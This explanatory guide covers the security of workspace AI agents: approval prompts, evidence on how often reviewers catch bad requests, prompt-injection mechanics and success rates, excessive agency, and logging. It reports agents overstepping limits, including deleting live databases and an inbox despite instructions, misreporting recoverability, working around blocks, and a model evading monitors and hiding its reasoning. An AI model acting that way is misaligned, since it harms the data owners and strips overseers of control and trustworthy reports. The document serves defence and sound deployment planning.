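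| Approval prompts in Slack | Not documented | Documented for access to the requester's own apps |

OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that @ChatGPT can ask to use apps connected to the requester's own account. One person's approval does not let others in the channel use those apps. The need for shared logins therefore comes from workspace agents, not from Slack.

When several people are taking part in a thread, @ChatGPT may ask someone to confirm that a task is for them. If a request expires, the person has to mention @ChatGPT again. The "Allow for a week" option, when it appears, keeps the approved level of access for seven days.

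OpenAI says that, for tools an admin connects, the connected account's permissions determine what @ChatGPT can read and do. It describes no approval request before each change, so an admin who gives @ChatGPT access to a mailbox may be letting it send emails that no one has individually approved. An admin who doesn't want @ChatGPT to send email can connect an account that lacks permission to send it.

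Everyone in a channel can see @ChatGPT's replies there, even when the information comes from one person's private apps. In the 12-person channel, the consultant could not ask @ChatGPT questions but could still read what it told a salesperson. Restricting @ChatGPT to certain channels doesn't stop employees from using it in direct messages, so an admin who wants to keep some company data from it has to leave that data out of its connections.

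## Whether people catch bad actions when asked to approve them

An approval request protects a customer only if the person answering it notices a problem with the proposed action. Most evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask for permission many times a day. A few experiments have used email, documents and purchases, which are closer to what a sales team would review.

### How often people approve

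Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8 per cent of all requests. Researchers learn more by asking people how they decide, or by planting a harmful request and seeing who refuses it.

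Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Checking an agent's finished work carefully does not seem to make people careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Similarly, a salesperson who proofreads every email may approve a database update without reading it closely.

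Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A training session about past incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make people review requests carefully.

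### Experiments with bad requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers refused it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, the agent needed the participant's approval for each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

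In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half the requests were for actions that broke the user's instructions. Some volunteers saw an ordinary prompt with a short description, while others also saw the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the combined effect of the action.

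| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 20 other volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The share of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who has just seen three suspicious requests will look closely at the fourth, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one suspicious request in a whole session. An office agent that works well will make bad requests even less often.

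There are also reasons to expect salespeople to do better than Anthropic's testers. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, while a salesperson knows the hospital and may have to deal with an angry buyer if something goes wrong. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for its automated alternative.

Yan's figure needs a different correction because some of the extra actions were arguably helpful. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68 per cent of the extra actions.

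### Why people miss them

Habituation is the loss of attention from repeatedly seeing the same kind of warning. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the group still answering late in a session. One person answering all 105 of the outreach agent's daily requests would reach the fiftieth around the middle of the day.

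Researchers studied related problems long before AI agents. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts what Bainbridge called an irony of automation, that people who supervise a machine lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. A sales team that stops writing its own emails could become worse at judging the ones the agent writes.

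Doctors override many of the warnings from prescribing software, often because the warning doesn't matter for that patient. But those warnings appear because the software has found a possible problem. Under Always ask, a request appears for every change, so a salesperson has even less reason to look closely at each one.

Even an attentive person can approve a bad action if the request lacks the necessary context. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the mistake. The outreach agent could make a similar mistake by emailing the right buyer a price meant for another hospital.

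Some approval requests show the action but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, counts user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a request to change a status in a customer database may not show that the change also triggers an email.

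Time pressure makes all this worse. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

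Most participants who failed did not realise it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Salespeople may therefore sincerely tell a manager that they are checking properly when they are not.

A visible mistake seemed to help participants catch hidden defects only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a recent visible mistake to keep a team alert.

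### What gets through in a month

Suppose the outreach agent makes 105 requests a day for 21 working days, one request in 500 is harmful, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful ones. The one-in-500 figure is invented, but the catch rate is close to Yan's result.

- 105 × 21 = 2,205 requests a month
- 2,205 ÷ 500 = 4.4 harmful requests
- 4.4 × 0.4 = 1.8 harmful requests that someone approves

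If harmful requests arise independently, the chance that none gets through in a month is about 17 per cent. The next table varies the number of requests and uses the catch rates from the experiments.

| Requests a day | Harmful requests a month | Approved if reviewers catch 14% | 45% | 60% | 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 65 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
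| 25 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The bottom row, which looks safest, covers only the emails. The agent makes its other 80 changes a day without asking for approval. At the same error rate, about 3.4 of those changes a month are harmful, though usually correctable.

For the emails alone, asking for approval less often helps only if people then look more carefully. If they catch 60 per cent of harmful emails, about five a year get through, whether the agent asks 105 times a day or 25. That number would rise to about 11 if the long stream of requests lowered the catch rate to 14 per cent, and fall to about three if fewer requests and better information raised it to 76 per cent.

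The 60 per cent figure is probably optimistic for Always ask. Divided among five salespeople, the 2,205 monthly requests come to about 440 each, of which fewer than one on average is harmful. None of the experiments tested people on harmful requests this rare.

A company can measure its own catch rate with dummy leads. An admin creates leads with colleagues' email addresses and gives some of the leads a detail that should cause the agent to make a mistake, such as an outdated price. The admin then counts how many of the resulting bad emails the salespeople refuse. The salespeople should know that tests happen but not when. Twenty bad emails are enough to distinguish a team that usually notices from one that almost never does, but they give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the team catches 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

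### Fewer requests and better previews

Asking for approval only for riskier actions saves time, but the evidence that it makes people more careful is mixed. Attention fell during Anthropic's sessions, which suggests that fewer requests would help people stay careful. But in Yan's experiment, a second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went beyond the task, because an AI model handled the harmless-looking ones. This group blocked 54 per cent of those seven, slightly less than the group that had to approve everything. An office agent makes far more than 18 requests a day, so a larger reduction in requests might still help.

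The timing of approval requests can matter as well as their number. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Confirming at points chosen by calculation during a task, rather than only at the end, cut the time taken by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. It helped because people caught errors before the agent built more work on them. Checking the lead's details before the outreach agent writes the email could save a rewrite.

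There is better evidence for showing reviewers more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvals of bad requests fell at each step:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
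| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The final rearrangement may also have helped, but with 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. It didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps; they approved seven of 30 with either display.

Making information easier to read can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people test a new display of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

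Better previews take longer to read, which is the strongest practical reason to pair them with fewer requests. Reviewing 25 email previews a day at 33 seconds each takes about 14 minutes, while answering 105 ordinary prompts at 16 seconds each takes about 29 minutes.

OpenAI describes no way for builders to redesign the approval card, but a builder can tell the agent to state the recipient, the price and the record the price came from before each request. The agent writes this summary itself and may repeat its own mistake, whereas the display that Hossain and colleagues tested took its facts from a separate log of the agent's actions. Salespeople should therefore open the original record to check any price quoted in an email.

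### Approving a plan or setting rules in advance

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down for their approach rather than any danger, so the difference is evidence that people engage more with plans, not that they catch more bad actions.

The outreach agent could list the day's 25 proposed emails, with each recipient and price, before sending any. A salesperson who sees them together may notice that two hospitals would receive very different offers. But the list only shows what the agent plans to do, so the builder should keep the approval setting for sending switched on.

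Rules set in advance did worse than expected. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. Overall, the group blocked only 40 per cent of such actions. If a company knows that an agent should never do something, turning the action off is safer than requiring approval.

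### A second reviewer, human or automated

If their mistakes were unrelated, two people who each catch 60 per cent of harmful requests would together catch 84 per cent, and 0.7 a month would get through instead of 1.8. But two salespeople who see the same card with the same missing price will tend to miss the same error, and each may count on the other to check. None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer. A second reviewer is most promising when they know something the first doesn't. For example, a manager might know which discounts the company has agreed. With workspace agents, that manager would have to send the emails from the drafts folder.

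Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate AI model, which does not get tired as a person does, to check actions before they happen. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to just 89.6 per cent.

Real cases are harder to catch than planted ones. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes work. The developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant confirmation, but noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

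OpenAI has a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which the agent had overstepped. But testers found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee of security.

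OpenAI says Auto-review in Codex also covers app actions that need approval. Workspace agents run on Codex, but Auto-review is not among the three approval settings OpenAI describes for them. A company that wants automated review for its outreach agent should ask OpenAI whether it is available, and then test it on sales emails, since the published rates come mainly from coding.

### The case for routine approval

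Reviewers who catch only 60 per cent of harmful actions still stop 2.6 of the 4.4 in a month. Supervision can also help against websites designed to manipulate their visitors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use such sites and could skip any step they disagreed with. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

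Approval slows an agent down, which is sometimes useful. Without it, an outreach agent with a faulty lead list could send hundreds of emails in minutes. If each email needs approval, even an inattentive salesperson will probably notice the tenth identical message.

Routine approval may plausibly also deter careless configuration, though this effect has not been measured. A builder who knows that colleagues will see every action has a reason to test the agent properly, and will hear complaints if it keeps requesting approval for pointless actions. Choosing "Never ask" removes that feedback.

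Approving an email makes someone responsible for it, which is fair only if they had the time and information to judge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability", and a company could easily use a salesperson's click to excuse a badly built agent. A fairer rule would make the person who approves an email responsible for what the card shows, such as the recipient and the text, and the agent's builder responsible for what it leaves out, including where a price came from and what else the action triggers.

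## What security and safety specialists warn about

Reviewers miss some bad requests, so how often an agent makes them matters. Security specialists worry most about outsiders who plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Safety researchers also study agents that go beyond their task with no attacker involved. Many of those giving these warnings sell products meant to reduce the risks, and much of the reassurance comes from OpenAI, which sells the agents.

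### Warnings at launch

OpenAI announced built-in safeguards against prompt injection in April 2026, but Reworked, a publication about workplace technology, noted that OpenAI gave no specifics. VentureBeat called the safeguards welcome but "not yet proven in the wild". A company could rely less on them by leaving its agent's send action off, but the agent can still put the wrong customer's details in a draft.

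VentureBeat also singled out the permission to publish agents that use personal credentials as risky. An Enterprise admin can withhold it from most roles, but people who have it can still publish an agent that gives colleagues more access than their own accounts allow, even if the agent uses a service account.

On launch day, Cabirou (2026) warned in *ChatGPT Workspace Agents Are Now in Your Enterprise. Who's Watching Them?* that anyone on a team could build an agent with access to files, Slack, email and customer records. Cabirou heads a company that markets an AI risk product. The warning applied more to Business workspaces, where agents were on from the start, than to Enterprise workspaces, where an admin had to enable them and could limit building to a few roles. Even in Enterprise, though, people allowed to build agents can still choose "Never ask" for apps that offer it.

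*OpenAI Workspace Agents Launch in ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) advised buyers to "keep some distance from the launch narrative" and check how much admins could control and see. By December, admins had a list of every agent, and those on Enterprise and Edu also had detailed logs, but admins still had no documented way to require approval for every email an agent sends.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. Developers train it to give the agent builder's instructions more weight than text from a web page, but the model can still treat one as the other. In a prompt injection, someone writes a passage that the agent follows as if it were a legitimate instruction.

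TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in emails, web pages, files or tool output. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account in the workspace. The outreach agent, for example, reads web forms that anyone can fill in and researches leads on websites the company doesn't control.

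A prompt injection can do much more harm if the agent can access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". OpenAI advises security teams to test an agent's abilities together as well as one at a time, because an agent that can access sensitive data and send messages could leak that data.

The outreach agent can open 600 lead records, read text written by strangers, and send information out through email or web searches. A passage planted in that text could cause the agent to include other leads' phone numbers in a reply, using only the permissions it already has. Removing any one of these three abilities would prevent this kind of leak but make the agent less useful to the sales team.

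| What the company removes | How | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | A separate agent does the web research without access to the customer database | A salesperson has to pass on the results | A planted passage can distort the research |
| Outside text | Staff enter the facts from each web form, and the agent does no web research | Someone has to read 40 forms a day | Staff may copy a planted passage into a record |
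| Ways to send data out | The agent saves drafts only and has no web search | Salespeople research the leads and send the emails | The agent can save false information in a draft or record |

Requiring approval for emails is less reliable than removing the send action, because approval depends on a salesperson noticing phone numbers that don't belong in the email. According to VentureBeat, Willison considers it unfair to expect ordinary users to spot signs of prompt injection. Email approval also doesn't prevent leaks through web searches.

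Some attacks outlast the run in which they happen. OpenAI's guide for security teams warns that a harmful instruction can persist in an agent's memory and affect other tasks or users. Someone checking a Slack channel's shared memory may spot an obvious instruction but could miss a plausible false fact.

### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic reported the results OpenAI published in August 2026 for the GPT-5.6 family. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time against Sol.

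A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a large improvement. It also included a test by Gray Swan, which develops attacks for testing AI systems. The test used 1,810 selected attacks that tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money.

| Test of indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks: success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
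| Gray Swan's attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first row shows an 18-fold improvement, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so the test may favour Astra. Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test.

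Neither figure is the probability that a company will suffer a breach, because most web forms contain no attack and an action constraint can stop an email even after an attack has misled the model. The figures also apply only to particular models. An outreach agent built on an older model may be much easier to mislead, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers newer models. The builder should look up the figures for the model the agent uses.

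Other developers also report progress. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect attacks.

### How small rates add up

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding, slightly below the rate implied by Gray Swan's result, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

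If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 40 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 8% | 34% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 3.77% | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attack attempts are not fully independent, as results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show. In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks got past its safeguards 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

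| Attempts against Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Attacks soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones, so the average rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The 63 per cent figure for 200 attempts is therefore probably too high for a typical agent, but it could be too low for a poorly configured one. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

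A company can't change the model's success rate, but it can reduce the number of attempts. If it normally gets 40 leads a day, 200 forms in one afternoon should stand out. The website could limit how many forms a sender submits and hold unusually long entries for a person to read. A patient attacker could still send one form a day from different addresses.

### OpenAI's safeguards and their limits

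OpenAI called prompt injection one of the most significant risks it defends against in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company's main defence is to find attacks before outsiders do and train its models to resist them, an approach it described for Atlas. Automated tests there uncovered a new class of prompt injection and led to a security update.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring customers' agents whenever they use tools, looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what users or OpenAI intend. This could catch a bad action even if the model doesn't recognise it as one. But OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to, and that it was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed.

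OpenAI says in its December guidance for admins that testing, monitoring, access controls and layered safeguards "do not eliminate" the risk of prompt injection. In its June whitepaper on apps, it tells admins who use Developer Mode to monitor for such attacks themselves.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the product. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, disclosed one called AgentForger in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 2026). The flaw could have let an outsider set up a workspace agent with an employee's access. OpenAI had fixed it in June. Only OpenAI can repair its software, but a company that lets fewer people build agents has fewer accounts exposed to flaws in the building tools.

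### Excessive agency

An agent has excessive agency if it can do more than its task requires, which lets a mistake or an attack cause more damage. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, included excessive agency in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It traced the problem to unnecessary functions and permissions, and to too much freedom to act without a check.

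The outreach agent could have all three problems. An email app with its delete action turned on has an unnecessary function, which an admin or builder can turn off. A database login that gives access to all 4,000 customer records instead of the 600 open leads has unnecessary permissions, which the database administrator can restrict. If the agent can send price offers without approval, it probably has too much freedom, and the builder can require approval.

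OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* covers similar risks under several headings, including tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. It also lists goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Attackers can do this through prompt injection, and they can then do more if the agent has excessive agency.

Even with narrow permissions, an agent can take actions that nobody requested. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but nobody asked the agent to sign a new contract. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager, while ordinary software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case.

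The outreach agent could make a similar mistake by promising delivery by Friday when the hospital's purchasing manager asks for it. The agent is allowed to write to the hospital and the address is correct, so no limit on recipients would stop the email. A salesperson could catch the promise before approving the email, but only by checking the delivery schedule. The company could also restrict the agent to a standard text that never mentions delivery dates, if the email app supports such a rule.

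OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For the outreach agent, that outcome depends heavily on the approval setting.

| Setting | Worst outcome in email and the database before a person decides |
|---|---|
| Drafts only, with automatic record updates | Bad drafts, and wrong scores, statuses and contact dates in 600 records |
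| Automatic updates, with approval for each email | The same, until someone approves a bad email |
| Automatic updates and emails | The same, plus a bad email to every lead |

The table assumes that the service account can change only those three fields. It also omits web search, through which the agent could disclose a record without sending an email. OpenAI similarly notes that using approval to stop an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data or close other routes by which the data could leave.

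### Damage without an attacker

Agents with working logins have destroyed data without any outsider misleading them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to make changes without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that it could not restore the data.

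In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request. The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions.

Email agents can fail in the same way. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said the open-source agent OpenClaw had begun deleting messages from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to wait for approval. According to Yue, the agent had lost the instruction when it condensed the record of a long session.

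Lemkin and Yue both relied on written instructions. An approval setting that the software enforces would have been safer, and turning off the delete action would have been safer still. PocketOS needed a token that could not delete anything and backups that the token could not reach. A workspace agent that uses a few chosen app actions can do less damage than a coding agent that can run any command. But the outreach agent could still overwrite hundreds of lead scores overnight, so the database should keep old values where the agent's account can't change them.

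Vague requests also cause trouble. IT Brew's *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when asked how companies could stop an earlier ChatGPT agent from accidentally exposing data, pointed to advice to turn off connections a task doesn't need and avoid open-ended requests. An example of such a request is telling the agent to take any action it likes on a user's email. For the outreach agent, "draft a reply that answers the hospital's question about gloves" is safer than "deal with the hospital".

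### How often models exceed their instructions

OpenAI measured this kind of error in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. In some tests, the model also received written instructions, called a confirmation policy, on when to ask the user for approval.

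| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but had much less effect on Astra's, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A company that switches to a better model should therefore not expect written instructions to remove the remaining errors. The tasks were unusually hard, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate for the outreach agent's 25 emails a day.

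OpenAI also tested what models do when something blocks them, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of cases and Astra in 19 per cent. In a separate test, when an automated reviewer refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of cases, mostly by attempting a very similar action, while Astra never did.

Builders should account for workarounds when writing constraints. If a rule blocks new emails to an address but not replies or forwards, an agent that keeps trying may reply or forward a message instead. Similarly, if a salesperson rejects an email and the agent proposes a slightly different one, the salesperson should review the second request as carefully as the first.

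The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block such activity. A sales agent does very different work, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave, but it shows that a model can improve at office tasks and get worse elsewhere.

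The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises another concern about Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*, arguing that it is dangerous for a model to misbehave less often but hide its actions better. OpenAI's results on evading monitors support the concern about hiding, though they come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. Organisations should therefore have someone check an agent's own account of a run against the mailbox and the database.

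Newer models do not always improve in this respect. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It also gives builders a reason to repeat their own tests whenever an agent's model changes.

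### Whether the risks are manageable

The warnings grew more urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CX Today, which covers customer service technology, argued that companies should worry most about agents that already have permission to use customer records, payments and email. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but an agent can combine them in ways nobody planned.

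Vincent Danen, who leads product security at the software company Red Hat, told CX Today that companies should not give an agent access to anything they don't want it to reveal, because nobody can defend against an undiscovered trick. Kristina Holt of the law firm Foot Anstey said the incidents showed why assurances about guardrails were not enough. The security company Check Point warned that an agent will not stay within its task on its own, and that a company remains accountable even if it buys its controls from someone else.

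Jeremy Kirk of Okta, which sells identity products, considers the guardrails around models easy to get around. In one of Okta's tests, an agent recognised that sharing a login token over an unencrypted channel would be a serious security violation, shared it anyway, and then expressed concern about having done so. Kirk argues that familiar practices such as narrow access, logging and regular reviews matter more than ever.

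| Warning | Control for the outreach agent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Danen: an agent may disclose anything it can read | Restrict its account to the 600 open leads | It can disclose any of those leads |
| Check Point: an agent will not stay within its task on its own | Turn off unneeded actions and constrain the rest | It can misuse the actions it needs |
| Kirk: attackers can get past a model's guardrails | Keep passwords and access tokens out of its files and instructions | It can still act through its connected accounts |

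The main argument that companies can manage these risks comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reaching that conclusion. In its April security overview, OpenAI says that the right workspace controls keep permissions, app access and monitoring manageable. In its August guide, it describes the underlying security ideas as familiar. Identity checks, narrow permissions and secure software development all existed before agents. The improvement from Sol to Astra also supports OpenAI's position.

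OpenAI adds that if controls are so strict that they make ordinary work difficult, employees may turn to tools the company doesn't govern. This is a serious objection to banning agents outright. A salesperson who can't use the outreach agent might paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no approval settings, constraints or logs.

OpenAI and its critics therefore agree on much of the practical advice, since both want companies to limit what an agent can reach. It is harder to decide how far to relax those limits as models improve. An attack success rate of 8.5 per cent in 15 attempts is still too high to let an agent that reads strangers' text send confidential data without a check. The same agent can reasonably update lead scores automatically, because the company can restore the old ones.

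## Monitoring agents and stopping them

A company can restore an overwritten lead score only if someone notices that it is wrong. When the outreach agent updates scores overnight without asking anyone, the company has to find mistakes by checking records of what the agent did. Those records are more detailed on some plans than on others.

### What each person can see

| View | Who can use it | What it shows | Plans |
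|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Analytics page | The builder and admins | Runs and unique users over time | Business, Enterprise, Edu |
| Agents area of the admin console | Workspace owners and admins | The organisation's agents, with recent activity, connected apps, schedules and memory files | Business, Enterprise, Edu |
| Compliance Platform | Anyone with a key that has the right permissions | Each agent's full configuration, every change to it and a trace of every run | Enterprise, Edu |

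The builder's page helps builders judge whether colleagues use the agent, but runs that quote the wrong price look the same there as good ones. The Agents area opened to workspace owners on 6 May 2026. On 22 May, OpenAI announced that admins on all three plans could view agents' activity and usage in the console.

Without the Compliance Platform, Business customers have to reconstruct a bad run from the console, the customer database's history and the mailbox's sent folder.

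The console's analytics also update too slowly to alert admins promptly. According to OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console*, credit figures typically refresh every one to six hours, and ChatGPT usage figures can take up to 48 hours.

A company needs an Admin key to use the Compliance Platform. The key is a secret string that lets a program download the records. OpenAI says an admin can grant a key access to some kinds of log, but only a workspace owner can grant broad compliance access. The company should create the key before it launches an agent, because a workspace owner may not be available when something goes wrong. It should also protect the key, since the logs can contain agents' instructions and the messages people send them.

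### What the logs record

OpenAI lists these events for workspace agents:

- changes to an agent, such as publishing or deleting it
- the start, completion or failure of a run
- messages the agent writes
- requests to an app and their completion, and which login the agent used
- use of a skill
- the creation, change or deletion of a trigger
- reading, writing or deleting a memory

For the hospital's enquiry, the log should therefore contain the start of the run, the database search, the draft, the email, the record update and the end of the run. Elastic's list of fields also includes the status of each request and a failure message if the run fails.

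The same list shows no field in the agent activity log for an email's recipient or text. Elastic also describes a separate log of requests to apps and their responses, but doesn't say whether that log covers workspace agents. To find out what the agent told the hospital, an investigator should open the sent folder.

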